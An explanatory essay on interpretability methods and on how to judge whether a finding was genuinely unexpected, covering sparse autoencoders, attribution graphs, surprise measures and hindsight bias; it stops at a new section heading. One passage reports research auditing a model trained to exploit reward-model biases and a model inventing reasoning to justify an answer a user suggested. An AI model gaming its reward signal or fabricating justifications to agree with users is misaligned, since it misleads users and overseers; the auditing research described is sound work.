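# Judging whether an interpretability finding was genuinely unanticipated

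## Why it matters whether a finding was expected

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network while it runs. A large language model develops its inner procedures through training on large amounts of text, rather than having them written by hand. These procedures are spread across billions of calculations per word, which developers cannot simply read. Researchers examine the calculations to try to work out which steps lead from a prompt to a reply.

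Interpretability researchers often report finding something nobody expected. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of two technical papers for general readers, Anthropic wrote that looking inside its Claude model taught its researchers many things they "wouldn't have guessed going in", such as that Claude settles on a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Anthropic also granted that other methods can analyse the same problems, and often have. The case for this particular method therefore depends in good part on the surprise, so it matters whether the findings were really unexpected, and to whom.

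### Features, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and probes

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network rewrites that list. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that stand for something a person can name. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about dogs.

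A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such features. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. If $x$ is the model's activity on one word, the SAE computes feature activities $a = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and then a reconstruction $\hat{x} = W_{dec}a + b_{dec}$. In one common version, training minimises

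$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises having many features active together. The dictionary has more entries than the list of numbers it rewrites; the one Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536. No one specifies which concepts the SAE should find. Jiang and colleagues name each feature afterwards by showing a language model ten phrases on which the feature is active and ten on which it is not, and asking what the active ones share. For the dog feature, the answer would be something like "mentions of dogs".

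An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw one. The method uses a close relative of the SAE to imitate what part of the model does at each layer. Each arrow's weight is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Since the graph describes an imitation of the model, the researchers then tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed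 the Texas features and switched on features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activity to detect a concept the researcher chose beforehand. For example, to test whether a model's activity carries the information that a name belongs to a basketball player, a researcher collects names of players and non-players, records the model's activity on each, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The probe can then predict whether a new name belongs to a player, but it can't detect any other concept.

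### Guessing first or searching first

Lindsey and colleagues contrast their approach with what they call "guess and probe", in which the researcher first thinks of a mechanism and then checks for it. They concede that simpler tools, such as probes, may be enough once the researcher has a hypothesis. But they argue that guessing is often the hard part, and that its difficulty multiplies with the effort each check takes.

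One can write this as a small sum. Suppose a researcher tests hypotheses one at a time, most plausible first, and the right one stands at place $n$ on the list. If each test costs $c$, the whole search costs about $nc$. Searching without a hypothesis means paying a fixed sum $F$ to train the dictionary, which $m$ studies can share, and then a sum $g$ to reach one finding by reading graphs. The second route is cheaper when

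$$nc > \frac{F}{m} + g .$$

Calling a finding a surprise means that $n$ was large, or that the right hypothesis was not on the list, in which case no amount of probing would have reached it. A large $n$ doesn't matter when $c$ is tiny. Lindsey and colleagues make this exception for finding which layer of a network performs a given step, because a program can try every layer in turn and nobody needs to guess.

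On the other side of the inequality, they report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. But they also report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so $g$ has to include the failures.

Some reasons to search first don't depend on whether the results surprise anyone. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) concerns the common practice of choosing a task, gathering examples of it and extracting a single circuit (a set of connected components) meant to explain them all. When a model handles different examples in different ways, this practice can blend several mechanisms into one misleading picture. The proposed remedy is to sort the examples into groups first and run the usual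 extraction on each group. Researchers can check whether that works without asking what anybody expected. The more popular argument for SAEs does depend on surprise.

### Known and unknown concepts

That argument arose from a run of disappointing results. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two large evaluations. The first, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared probes on SAE features with probes on the model's raw activity across 113 yes-or-no tasks. The SAE features added no predictive power, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. The second, by Wu and colleagues (2025), used a list of 500 concepts. Ordinary classifiers detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and so did asking a language model. Prompting also beat the SAE at steering, which means making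 a model's replies contain a given concept.

A team at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, had the same problem with the safety task of detecting users who want help with something harmful, including those who disguise the request. Plain probes detected these users almost perfectly, even when the disguises were absent from the training data. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new disguises. The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

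Peng and colleagues do not dispute these results, but they point out that in every one of these tasks the researcher supplies the concept, which makes it an input. They argue that SAEs should do badly here because a reconstruction of the model's activity holds less information than the activity itself, so someone who already has labelled examples does better to work from the original. Unlike a probe, an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts, and Peng and colleagues hold that its successes come from tasks in which the concept is an output.

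Their first main example is Movva and colleagues (2025), who trained an SAE on news headlines and picked out the features that predict how many readers engage with a headline. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The second is Lindsey and colleagues' work on Haiku, including how the model adds 36 and 59. It combines a feature for a last digit of 5 with another for "about 40 plus about 50" to get 95.

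Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable tool is less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If a feature for headlines misses half of them, a researcher can still identify the concept, label the headlines directly and check whether the correlation holds. This is compatible with the conclusion of Smith and colleagues, who kept using SAEs to explore failures that nobody can explain.

The distinction is useful and explains why the same tool received both good and bad reviews. But it sorts concepts by whether the researcher specified them, and a researcher could still have thought of a concept they did not specify. The dictionary that Movva and colleagues learned from headlines contains entries for "how to" questions, direct demands and cats. If one of these had predicted clicks, it would have counted as an output of the method, even though many editors could have named it themselves.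 Peng and colleagues write that routes like the one in the addition example are "difficult to forecast". That may well be true, but they did not ask anyone to forecast them.

Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to look for unexpected correlations in text. So that a computer could apply their test, they searched for pairs of features that often occur in the same document but have labels with different meanings, which excludes pairs like "dog" and "pet". In the Pile, a large and widely used collection of training text, they found that question-and-answer formats were linked to software, and biographies to category labels. The first link came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and the second came from Wikipedia articles. Jiang and colleagues note that both sites are major sources of the Pile. Anyone who knew the Pile's make-up could have predicted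 both links, but a newcomer probably could not.

So a finding is "unknown" only relative to particular people. A result can be news to the public but familiar to specialists, or new to the researchers who report it but already published elsewhere. For the choice between SAEs and probes, the relevant people are those who would otherwise list the hypotheses, usually specialists in the field. The public's surprise at a result is no reason to prefer either tool. The comparisons with language models and topic models are still useful because they show the SAE doing better than some other ways of generating hypotheses, but they don't show what a well-informed person would have listed.

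### What goes wrong in each direction

Whether a finding was expected affects how much credit the method deserves, but not whether the finding is true. The swap from Texas to California would be equally good evidence if every reader had predicted the two-step route. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a mechanism found in a model as a candidate hypothesis about the outside world, which then needs independent evidence. That requirement is the same whether or not the result is surprising.

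If researchers overstate their surprise, the method gets credit for results that a simpler one would have produced. Something close to this has already happened with SAEs. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that harmful and harmless prompts in their own data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, so a classifier could separate them by formatting alone. The team thought it could plausibly have found this flaw by other means, given more time, although the discovery seemed to support searching without a hypothesis. Kantamneni and colleagues also matched SAEs at this sort of task with simple baselines. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an informal account of such experiments, describes a repeated pattern in which researchers were at first misled by promising results that vanished once they had tried hard to build a strong alternative. For a claim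 of surprise, the matching alternative is a set of written predictions from an informed person, which researchers seldom include. Whether a finding was expected also bears on how much to invest in a method. The dictionary behind the Haiku graphs has 30 million features and is expensive to train, and Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real discovery. Once readers have seen the Dallas graph, they find it hard to imagine how else the model could have reached its answer, and all of them are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how foreseeable a known outcome was. If reviewers and funders discount surprises for this reason, researchers will drift towards tools that find only what somebody thought to look for, which are poorly suited to checking a model for hidden faults.

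Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, an auxiliary system that scores replies during training. They found features for those biases and were surprised that one was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, whatever the topic. When they presented the same questions without the dialogue format, the feature was active in only one of the 100. Someone who had tested only prompts related to the biases would have missed this. In another experiment in the same paper, on a model inventing steps to justify an answer the user has suggested, the researchers say that they had a clear guess beforehand, so the experiment does not simulate a harder audit. Because one paper can contain both expected and unexpected findings, each finding has to be credited separately.

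Lindsey and colleagues asked whether their case studies had revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed in advance. "Our subjective answer is yes," they wrote, adding that they had not formally registered hypotheses beforehand or run a blinded comparison. Four kinds of evidence can help establish whether a finding was expected. The most common is testimony like theirs, in which authors state what they expected. Earlier papers and forum posts can show that somebody had already described or proposed the finding. Predictions written down before the result show what people expected before they could adjust their views to fit it. Where no such predictions exist, researchers can still run blind tests afterwards, in which people or language models that have not seen the result try to predict it or pick it out from false alternatives.

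## What "unanticipated" means and how surprise can be measured

Anyone who claims that a finding was unanticipated has to say who failed to anticipate it, as of what date, and how specifically the finding is being described. Otherwise nobody can check the claim, because changing any of these can make a surprising finding an expected one.

### The reference group, the grain and the date

The reference group is the set of people whose expectations count. Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, wanted a mathematical definition of surprise for the study of vision. They held that the same data can surprise different observers by different amounts, or the same observer by different amounts at different times. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, came to a similar view because programs that search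 databases for patterns find far more than anyone wants to read, and a pattern's structure doesn't determine whether a given reader will care about it. They therefore measured each pattern against the reader's beliefs, which have to be recorded beforehand with a level of confidence. In their example, someone at a university is 85% confident that students rate instructors more highly than courses. A new evaluation that fits this belief raises the confidence to 89%, and one that contradicts it lowers the confidence to 79%. The second evaluation is more unexpected because it changes the confidence more.

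The size of the group matters as well as its expertise. Suppose each specialist independently has a 5% chance of thinking of a certain mechanism. The chance that nobody in a team of 20 thinks of it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. In a field of 100 it is about 0.6%. A team can therefore report quite truthfully that the mechanism had occurred to none of its members, even though it had almost certainly occurred to somebody elsewhere. (Real specialists read the same papers, so their blind spots overlap, and a whole field will miss things more often than this sum implies.)

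Grain is how specifically someone describes the finding. In increasing detail, someone could describe the rhyming result as Claude planning ahead, as Claude settling on a rhyme before it writes the line, or as a list of the exact features involved and where they become active. Many people may have expected the first and nobody the last. Changing the grain can make any finding count as anticipated or unanticipated, so authors shouldn't be free to choose it after the fact. A sensible rule is to use the grain at which they claim the finding matters. If their main claim is that language models plan, the test is whether the reference group expected planning, not whether it foresaw the exact features.

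The date matters because expectations change during a study. If a team sees a hint of planning in its first graph in January and runs the decisive test in March, the March result surprises nobody on the team, although the finding may well have been unanticipated in December. To judge a method that searches without a hypothesis, the useful date is the day before the method produced its first relevant output. A later date makes the finding look more expected than it was, because the method's output has already changed what people expect. A much earlier date leaves out what the group learned from other sources in the meantime, so the finding looks less expected than it was.

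The sociologist Robert Merton proposed a stricter test in 1948, which Foster and Ellis (2014) quote at length in *Serendipity and its study*. He described how an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" can lead researchers to a new theory. By "unanticipated" he meant that a study designed to test one hypothesis yields, as a by-product, an observation that bears on theories not in question when the study began. This definition makes the investigators the reference group and the start of their research the reference date. It works well for a laboratory experiment but poorly for an open-ended search. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder with no hypothesis in mind has no original question to compare a result against, so Merton's definition would count either all of their findings as by-products or none of them.

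Merton's second word, "anomalous", means that the observation seems inconsistent with prevailing theory or other established facts. A finding can be unanticipated without being anomalous, because people may have had no theory for it to contradict.

### Unconceived and discounted results

In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) draw a related distinction between two words that psychologists and neuroscientists often use interchangeably. Something is novel if the observer has not met it before, which one checks by searching the observer's memory. It is surprising if it conflicts with what the observer expected, which one checks by comparing it with that expectation. They write, "Something can be unanticipated without being un-experienced." For example, a researcher who knows a mechanism well can still be surprised to find it in a model where they expected a different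 one. But someone who has never wondered how a language model adds two numbers has no expectation for the answer to contradict, even if the answer is new to them.

An "unexpected" result in interpretability can be either discounted, meaning someone in the reference group thought of it but judged it unlikely, or unconceived, meaning nobody in the group thought of it. Searching without a hypothesis can find unconceived results that guessing would miss, but for discounted results it can only save effort.

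In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave the best-known argument that unconceived possibilities are common. He argued that scientific communities have repeatedly failed to conceive of plausible alternatives to their fundamental theories, and probably still do. He was criticizing eliminative inference, which means reaching a conclusion by ruling out all its competitors. Konstantinou (2022), in seminar notes on Stanford's argument, traces the worry back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone can dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable. Guessing and probing is open to the same objection. If a researcher thinks of three mechanisms, tests them all and accepts the survivor, the inference is good only if the true mechanism was among the three.

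*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) disputes Stanford's reading of history, denying that the record provides evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular domains of science. On this view, the real difficulty for people who believe current theories is to show that such alternatives probably don't exist, which they may be able to do in the long run. Even if Stanford is right about science in general, showing that a particular finding about a language model was unconceived requires evidence about what particular people had thought of by a particular date.

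That evidence is harder to get for unconceived results than for discounted ones. A specialist who considered planning and rejected it may have said so in a paper or a forum post, but nobody records not having thought of something. A claim that a result was unconceived therefore rests on not having found a counterexample, and a single earlier post that mentions the idea could refute it.

### Surprisal

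The simplest measure of surprise needs only the probability that someone gave to a result beforehand. If that probability was $p$, the surprisal is

$$s = -\log_2 p ,$$

which is measured in bits. A result with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. A result that was certain has a surprisal of zero.

Suppose a specialist is about to see how a model writes rhyming verse. She thinks it probably improvises, choosing each word as it comes and finding a rhyme only at the end of the line. She gives some probability to planning and the rest to "something not on my list". She then studies the attribution graphs and the follow-up tests, and revises her beliefs.

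| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improvisation | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Planning | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Catch-all | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The surprisal of planning is $-\log_2 0.15$, or 2.74 bits, slightly less than the 3 bits for three heads in a row from a fair coin. Planning was a fairly mild example of a discounted result for her.

Surprisal depends heavily on how finely a result is described. Old television sets showed random black and white dots, called snow, when they had no signal. If a screen has 100 by 100 dots and each is equally likely to be black or white, every frame has a surprisal of 10,000 bits, yet viewers aren't surprised by each new frame. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the "snow-screen paradox". Any attribution graph described down to each feature and weight would likewise have been very improbable. A large surprisal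 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other results that the forecaster could have named at the same level of detail.

A second weakness of surprisal, according to *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018), is that it equates "unlikely" with "unexpected", and so ignores what a person already believes and how the result changes it. Two people might both give planning a probability of 0.15, one because they are convinced that models improvise, and the other because they have no idea and have spread their belief evenly over six or seven possibilities. If the model turns out to plan, the surprisal is the same for both, but only the first person has learned that they were wrong about something.

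### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi's measure was designed to deal with this. They define surprise as the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing the data. If $P(M)$ is the earlier probability of hypothesis $M$, and $P(M \mid D)$ its probability after the data $D$, the Bayesian surprise is

$$S = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)} .$$

Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones. It is zero if the data leave every belief where it was. With the specialist's numbers, it comes to

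$$0.03\log_2\frac{0.03}{0.70} + 0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.15} + 0.02\log_2\frac{0.02}{0.15} \approx -0.136 + 2.530 - 0.058 ,$$

or about 2.34 bits. (Itti and Baldi proposed calling the unit a "wow".)

The Bayesian surprise is a little below the surprisal of 2.74 bits because the specialist still has some doubt. If the evidence had made her certain of planning, the two figures would have been equal. If it had only moved her to 0.50 for improvisation and 0.35 for planning, with the catch-all unchanged, the Bayesian surprise would have been 0.19 bits. Surprisal measures how unlikely the finding seemed beforehand, whereas Bayesian surprise also depends on how convincing the evidence was.

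By this measure, television snow soon stops being surprising, because the first burst changes the viewer's beliefs about what is on and later frames change nothing. Itti and Baldi make the general point that data that are very improbable under both of two competing hypotheses are a strong outlier but carry very little surprise, because they don't help anyone choose between the hypotheses. The same is true in interpretability research when an odd feature turns up in a graph and fits planning and improvisation equally badly.

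They tested the idea by recording the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average by this measure, and it predicted gaze better than five rival measures, including one based on outliers. But this version of the measure used only colour, movement and similar properties of small image patches, not the viewers' higher-level beliefs. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attention to video, but only weak support for applying the formula to scientific opinions.

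The formula for Bayesian surprise gives a different answer when the earlier and later beliefs are swapped, and *Human Perception of Surprise* presents both versions as acceptable. In the invented example, the reversed version gives 3.22 bits instead of 2.34, so a figure without its direction is ambiguous. Bayesian surprise also shrinks as evidence accumulates. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes how a long run of data makes an observer "stubborn", so that a rare but meaningful anomaly has little effect on the observer's beliefs. Researchers with ten years of evidence for improvisation might barely change their minds after one contrary graph, even if the graph was right. One suggested correction compares the observer's informed beliefs with those of a novice who began with no preference among the hypotheses.

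*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) counts 18 measures of surprise and finds no consensus on which is right. It sorts them into four families, according to whether a measure concerns a failed prediction, a probable change in the environment, the observer's confidence, or the amount by which beliefs change. In its opening example, a person expects a warm morning and opens the curtains to see fresh snow. They may be surprised because their prediction failed, which surprisal measures, or because they now have to trust the weather forecast less, which Bayesian surprise measures.

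Surprisal has a practical advantage for checking claims about interpretability findings because it needs only one number, which a person can write down before the result. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) points out that nobody can calculate Bayesian surprise until beliefs have changed. That paper is about the brain, which seems to respond to surprise within 400 milliseconds, but the timing also matters for researchers. To use Bayesian surprise, they would have to record their beliefs before and after the result, and a team that skipped the first record would have to reconstruct it once it knew the answer.

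### Results that fall in the catch-all

Suppose the evidence had pointed to a mechanism the specialist had never considered, instead of improvisation or planning. For example, the model might draft several complete lines in parallel and discard all but one. (This example is also invented.) She had given the catch-all "something not on my list" a probability of 0.15, so its surprisal is 2.74 bits, the same as for planning. It seems wrong for an idea that had never crossed her mind to score the same as one she had weighed.

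The 2.74 bits is the surprisal of the whole catch-all, not of the parallel drafts. She never divided the 0.15 among the mechanisms it might contain, because she would have had to list them. If the catch-all held ten equally likely mechanisms, each had a probability of 0.015 and a surprisal of about 6.1 bits. If it held a hundred, each had a surprisal of about 9.4 bits. Her forecast gives no basis for choosing between these figures. No mechanism in the catch-all could have had a probability above 0.15, so the surprisal of an unconceived result is at least 2.74 bits, but the forecast doesn't determine its exact value.

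Asking her afterwards what she would have said doesn't solve the problem, because asking requires describing the mechanism to her, which adds it to her list.

Whether a result falls in the catch-all also depends on how broadly the specialist defined her other options. Someone could argue that drafting several lines and choosing one is a kind of planning, which was already on her list. A forecaster who uses a catch-all therefore has to say in advance what would count as planning.

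Economists have studied a closely related problem, called growing awareness, which is how people should revise their probabilities when they discover a possibility they had not considered. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose that the new possibility takes some share of the total probability and the old ones shrink in proportion, so that their odds against one another stay the same. The specialist gave improvisation 0.70 and planning 0.15, a ratio of 14 to 3. If we ignore the catch-all and she gives parallel drafts 0.40 on hearing of the idea, the remaining 0.60 splits 14 to 3, which gives improvisation about 0.49 and planning about 0.11.

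The rule fixes the ratio of 14 to 3, but she has to supply the 0.40 herself after she becomes aware of the idea. So the theory describes how to reason sensibly after a conceptual surprise, and we can't use it to measure how surprising the idea was.

Karni and Vierø make the distinction between unconceived and discounted results more precise. They separate discoveries that add something new to a person's universe, such as a consequence they had never considered, from discoveries that give a positive probability to events they had treated as impossible. The second kind is the extreme case of discounting. An event given a probability of zero has infinite surprisal, and ordinary updating can't raise its probability, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

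The assumption that the old odds stay the same is also open to question. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relaxed it so that a discovery can rule out some of what a person used to think possible. Interpretability probably needs this more general version. Evidence that the model drafts whole lines in parallel might well rule out improvisation, so the odds of improvisation to planning would not stay at 14 to 3.

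### Surprising, important and true

A surprising finding need not matter much. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin distinguish unexpected patterns from patterns that a person can act on. If only 8% of students return their course evaluations, when 60% to 90% is normal, the head of department will be surprised but has no influence over response rates. If a popular professor gets good ratings yet again, nobody is surprised, but the head can now nominate him for a teaching award. Merton used his third word, "strategic", for a different standard of importance, that the observation must have implications for general theory. The formatting flaw that Smith and colleagues found in their own prompts was worth knowing about, but it had little to do with how language models work in general. The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin would interest theorists even if all of them had predicted it.

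A surprising finding can also be the result of a mistake. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin call a belief "hard" if no new evidence should change it. If a report lists more responses than there are students on the course, the reader should conclude that the report is wrong. One hard belief in interpretability is that the layers of an ordinary language model run in a fixed order, so a diagram in which a late layer influences an earlier one on the same word has a bug.

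Most surprising findings contradict softer beliefs than that, and for these one can calculate how much to trust a positive result. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a hypothesis before the test. The test's power, $w$, is the chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true, and its false-positive rate, $f$, is the chance of one if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hypothesis after a positive result is

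$$\frac{w\,\pi}{w\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Suppose a test with 80% power and a 10% false-positive rate is run on 1,000 hypotheses that each have a 5% chance of being true. About 50 are true, and the test detects 40 of them. Of the 950 false ones, 95 also come out positive, so only 40 of the 135 positive results, or about 30%, are correct. If the same test is run on 1,000 hypotheses that each have a 50% chance of being true, it yields 400 correct positives and 50 false ones, so about 89% are correct. A reader should therefore doubt most of the positive results in the first group and believe most of those in the second, even though the experiments are equally good.

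This is consistent with the earlier point that the swap from Texas to California is equally good evidence whether or not anyone expected it. In the example, a positive result multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by eight (0.80 divided by 0.10) whatever the starting odds, so even odds become 8 to 1 in favour, while odds of 19 to 1 against become 19 to 8 against. Surprising findings therefore need stronger confirmation before they count as discoveries. A second positive result from an independent test would raise the probability of the 5% hypothesis to about 77%, and a third to about 96%. A single test could raise it to 89%, but only if its false-positive rate were around 0.5%.

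The second test must be independent of the first. Drawing the same graph again with the same dictionary of features doesn't count, because a flaw in the dictionary would affect both graphs. A better second test is to suppress the features in the model itself and see whether the answer changes, since this depends less on the imitation of the model used to draw the graph.

The 5% also has to be a reasonable estimate, meaning that about one in twenty such hypotheses turns out to be true. A newcomer to the Pile might give a 5% probability to its link between question-and-answer formats and software, where an expert would have given it 90%. The expert has no reason to demand more proof because the newcomer was surprised. The reference group matters here, as it does for credit, because a low probability counts against a finding only when it comes from people with good grounds for it.

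The calculation is awkward for methods that search without a hypothesis. They turn up many candidates that nobody had particular reason to believe, and the false ones look just as surprising as the true ones. If researchers then publish only the most striking candidates, the proportion of errors in print may be higher still. For a result that nobody had conceived of, there is no recorded probability to put into the formula, but the probability assigned to the catch-all sets an upper limit. In the specialist's forecast, that limit was 15% for any mechanism missing from her list. After one positive result on the test above, she should give the parallel drafts a probability of at most 59%.

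## How knowing a result distorts memory and judgment

People who did not record their expectations before seeing a result have to reconstruct them afterwards, when hindsight bias may affect their answers. Psychologists have studied this bias since the 1970s. Their experiments mostly concern historical events, medical cases and general knowledge, but a few concern scientific results.

### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

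"Hindsight bias" covers three errors that are easy to confuse. The specialist who gave planning a probability of 15% before she saw how a model writes rhyming verse might make any of them. She might misremember her forecast and say she had thought planning about as likely as not. She might see the result as inevitable, reasoning that a model trained on so much verse was bound to plan. Or she might see it as foreseeable and say that any competent specialist could have predicted it. *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* looked for all three errors in people's judgments about the pandemic and found that the bias differed between them, so evidence of one isn't automatically evidence of the others.

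An outcome can be inevitable without being foreseeable. If a bridge has a hidden crack, its collapse may be certain even though no inspector could have known. Similarly, training determines how a model writes verse before any researcher looks inside, but that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted what the researcher would find. Arguing that a mechanism had to be there therefore doesn't show that anyone expected it.

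Mistakes about foreseeability can have serious consequences. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, recall that an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for failing to warn of an earthquake that killed 300 people. In their view, the court claimed that the group should have known more than it really did. (An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.)

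Psychologists use two main designs to measure the bias. In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn the outcome and then try to recall what they forecast. In the hypothetical design, researchers randomly assign people to learn the outcome or not, and ask those who learn it how they would have answered without it. The memory design measures each person's error directly, but it needs the original forecasts, which hardly anyone records for interpretability findings. The hypothetical design doesn't need them, but it measures only an average difference between groups, so it can't show whether a particular reader who calls a finding obvious is biased or would have predicted it.

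### Fischhoff's experiments on judged likelihood

Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments with students in Israel. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), he gave them short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group received nothing else. The other four groups each read an additional sentence that presented a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of the four sentences were false. All the students then estimated the probability of every outcome based on the description.

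For one set of students who read about the Gurkha war, the average probabilities were as follows.

| Outcome | Students who had read no outcome | Students who had read that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than uninformed students did, no matter which outcome it was. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the first group's estimates were higher in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

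Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read no outcome rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 on average on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Likewise, a reader who knows that a model plans its rhymes may see a passing remark about planning in an old paper as a clear prediction.

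Some of the rise in probability could be legitimate, because an outcome is itself evidence about how likely it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) illustrates this with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws five times, replacing the ball after each draw. The first four draws give two of each colour, and the fifth is blue. A person who began with no preference among the possible proportions should give blue a probability of one half before the fifth draw and 4/7, or about 57%, after it. Similarly, someone who learns that the British won may have learned something real about colonial wars.

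Fischhoff's next two experiments are therefore better evidence of a mistake. In the first, 80 students read an outcome and were then asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not known it. In the second, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who did not know what had happened. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Guessing what uninformed people would have answered is close to what a reviewer does when judging whether a result would have surprised the field, and students did this about as badly as they set aside their own knowledge in the first experiment.

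He suggested that people absorb an outcome into what they know about an event so quickly that they don't notice. They may also reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the points where events could have gone differently, just as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings. An attribution graph probably encourages this reasoning, since it leaves out the mechanisms a specialist might have expected instead.

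### Remembered predictions and the shift index

Fischhoff and Beyth used the memory design. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some time after the trip, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their estimates and then to say which of the events had happened.

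About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may pay less attention to things that fail to happen. If so, an author's memory of having expected a mechanism will be less reliable if that mechanism turned out to be true than if it didn't.

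The students also forgot how often they had been wrong. They later believed that 10% of the events they had originally given a 0% chance had happened. But they remembered giving a probability below 30% to very few of the events that had happened. Other students, who had made no forecasts, showed much the same bias when they tried to say what they would have predicted. Making a forecast therefore did little to protect the students' memories, so a written forecast is useful because someone can consult it later.

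Psychologists often describe the size of a memory error with a shift index, which measures how far the recalled probability has moved towards the outcome as a share of the distance it could have moved. If $p$ is the original probability, $r$ the recalled one and $o$ the outcome, with $o$ equal to 100% for an event that happened and 0% for one that did not, the index is

$$\frac{r-p}{o-p} .$$

Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of a person who predicted an event with a probability of 30% and later remembers having said 50%. If the event happened, the index is

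$$\frac{50-30}{100-30} = \frac{20}{70} \approx 0.29 .$$

An index of zero means the person recalled the forecast perfectly, and an index of 1 means they remember having been certain of the outcome. A negative index means the memory has moved away from the outcome. The index is unreliable for forecasts that were nearly right. Someone who gave 95% to an event that happened and recalls 90% has an index of −1, although the memory is wrong by only five percentage points.

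Fischhoff and Beyth did not report this index, but one can estimate it from lines they fitted to the typical recalled figures. For an original forecast of 30%, the lines give a recalled figure of about 65% if the student believed the event had happened, and about 26% if not. The corresponding indices are 0.50 and 0.14. The first is fairly uncertain because few events with low forecasts came true.

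A similar calculation works for Fischhoff's groups. The four outcomes of each event had an average probability of 25%, which could rise by at most 75 points, so the average rise of 10.8 points corresponds to an index of about 0.14. If the specialist's memory shifted by that much, she would recall giving planning a probability of about 27% instead of 15%, and its surprisal would fall from 2.74 bits to 1.9. With an index of 0.50, she would recall 57.5%, and the surprisal would be 0.8 bits. In both cases, she would conclude from memory that planning had surprised her less than it did.

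### Judging the results of experiments

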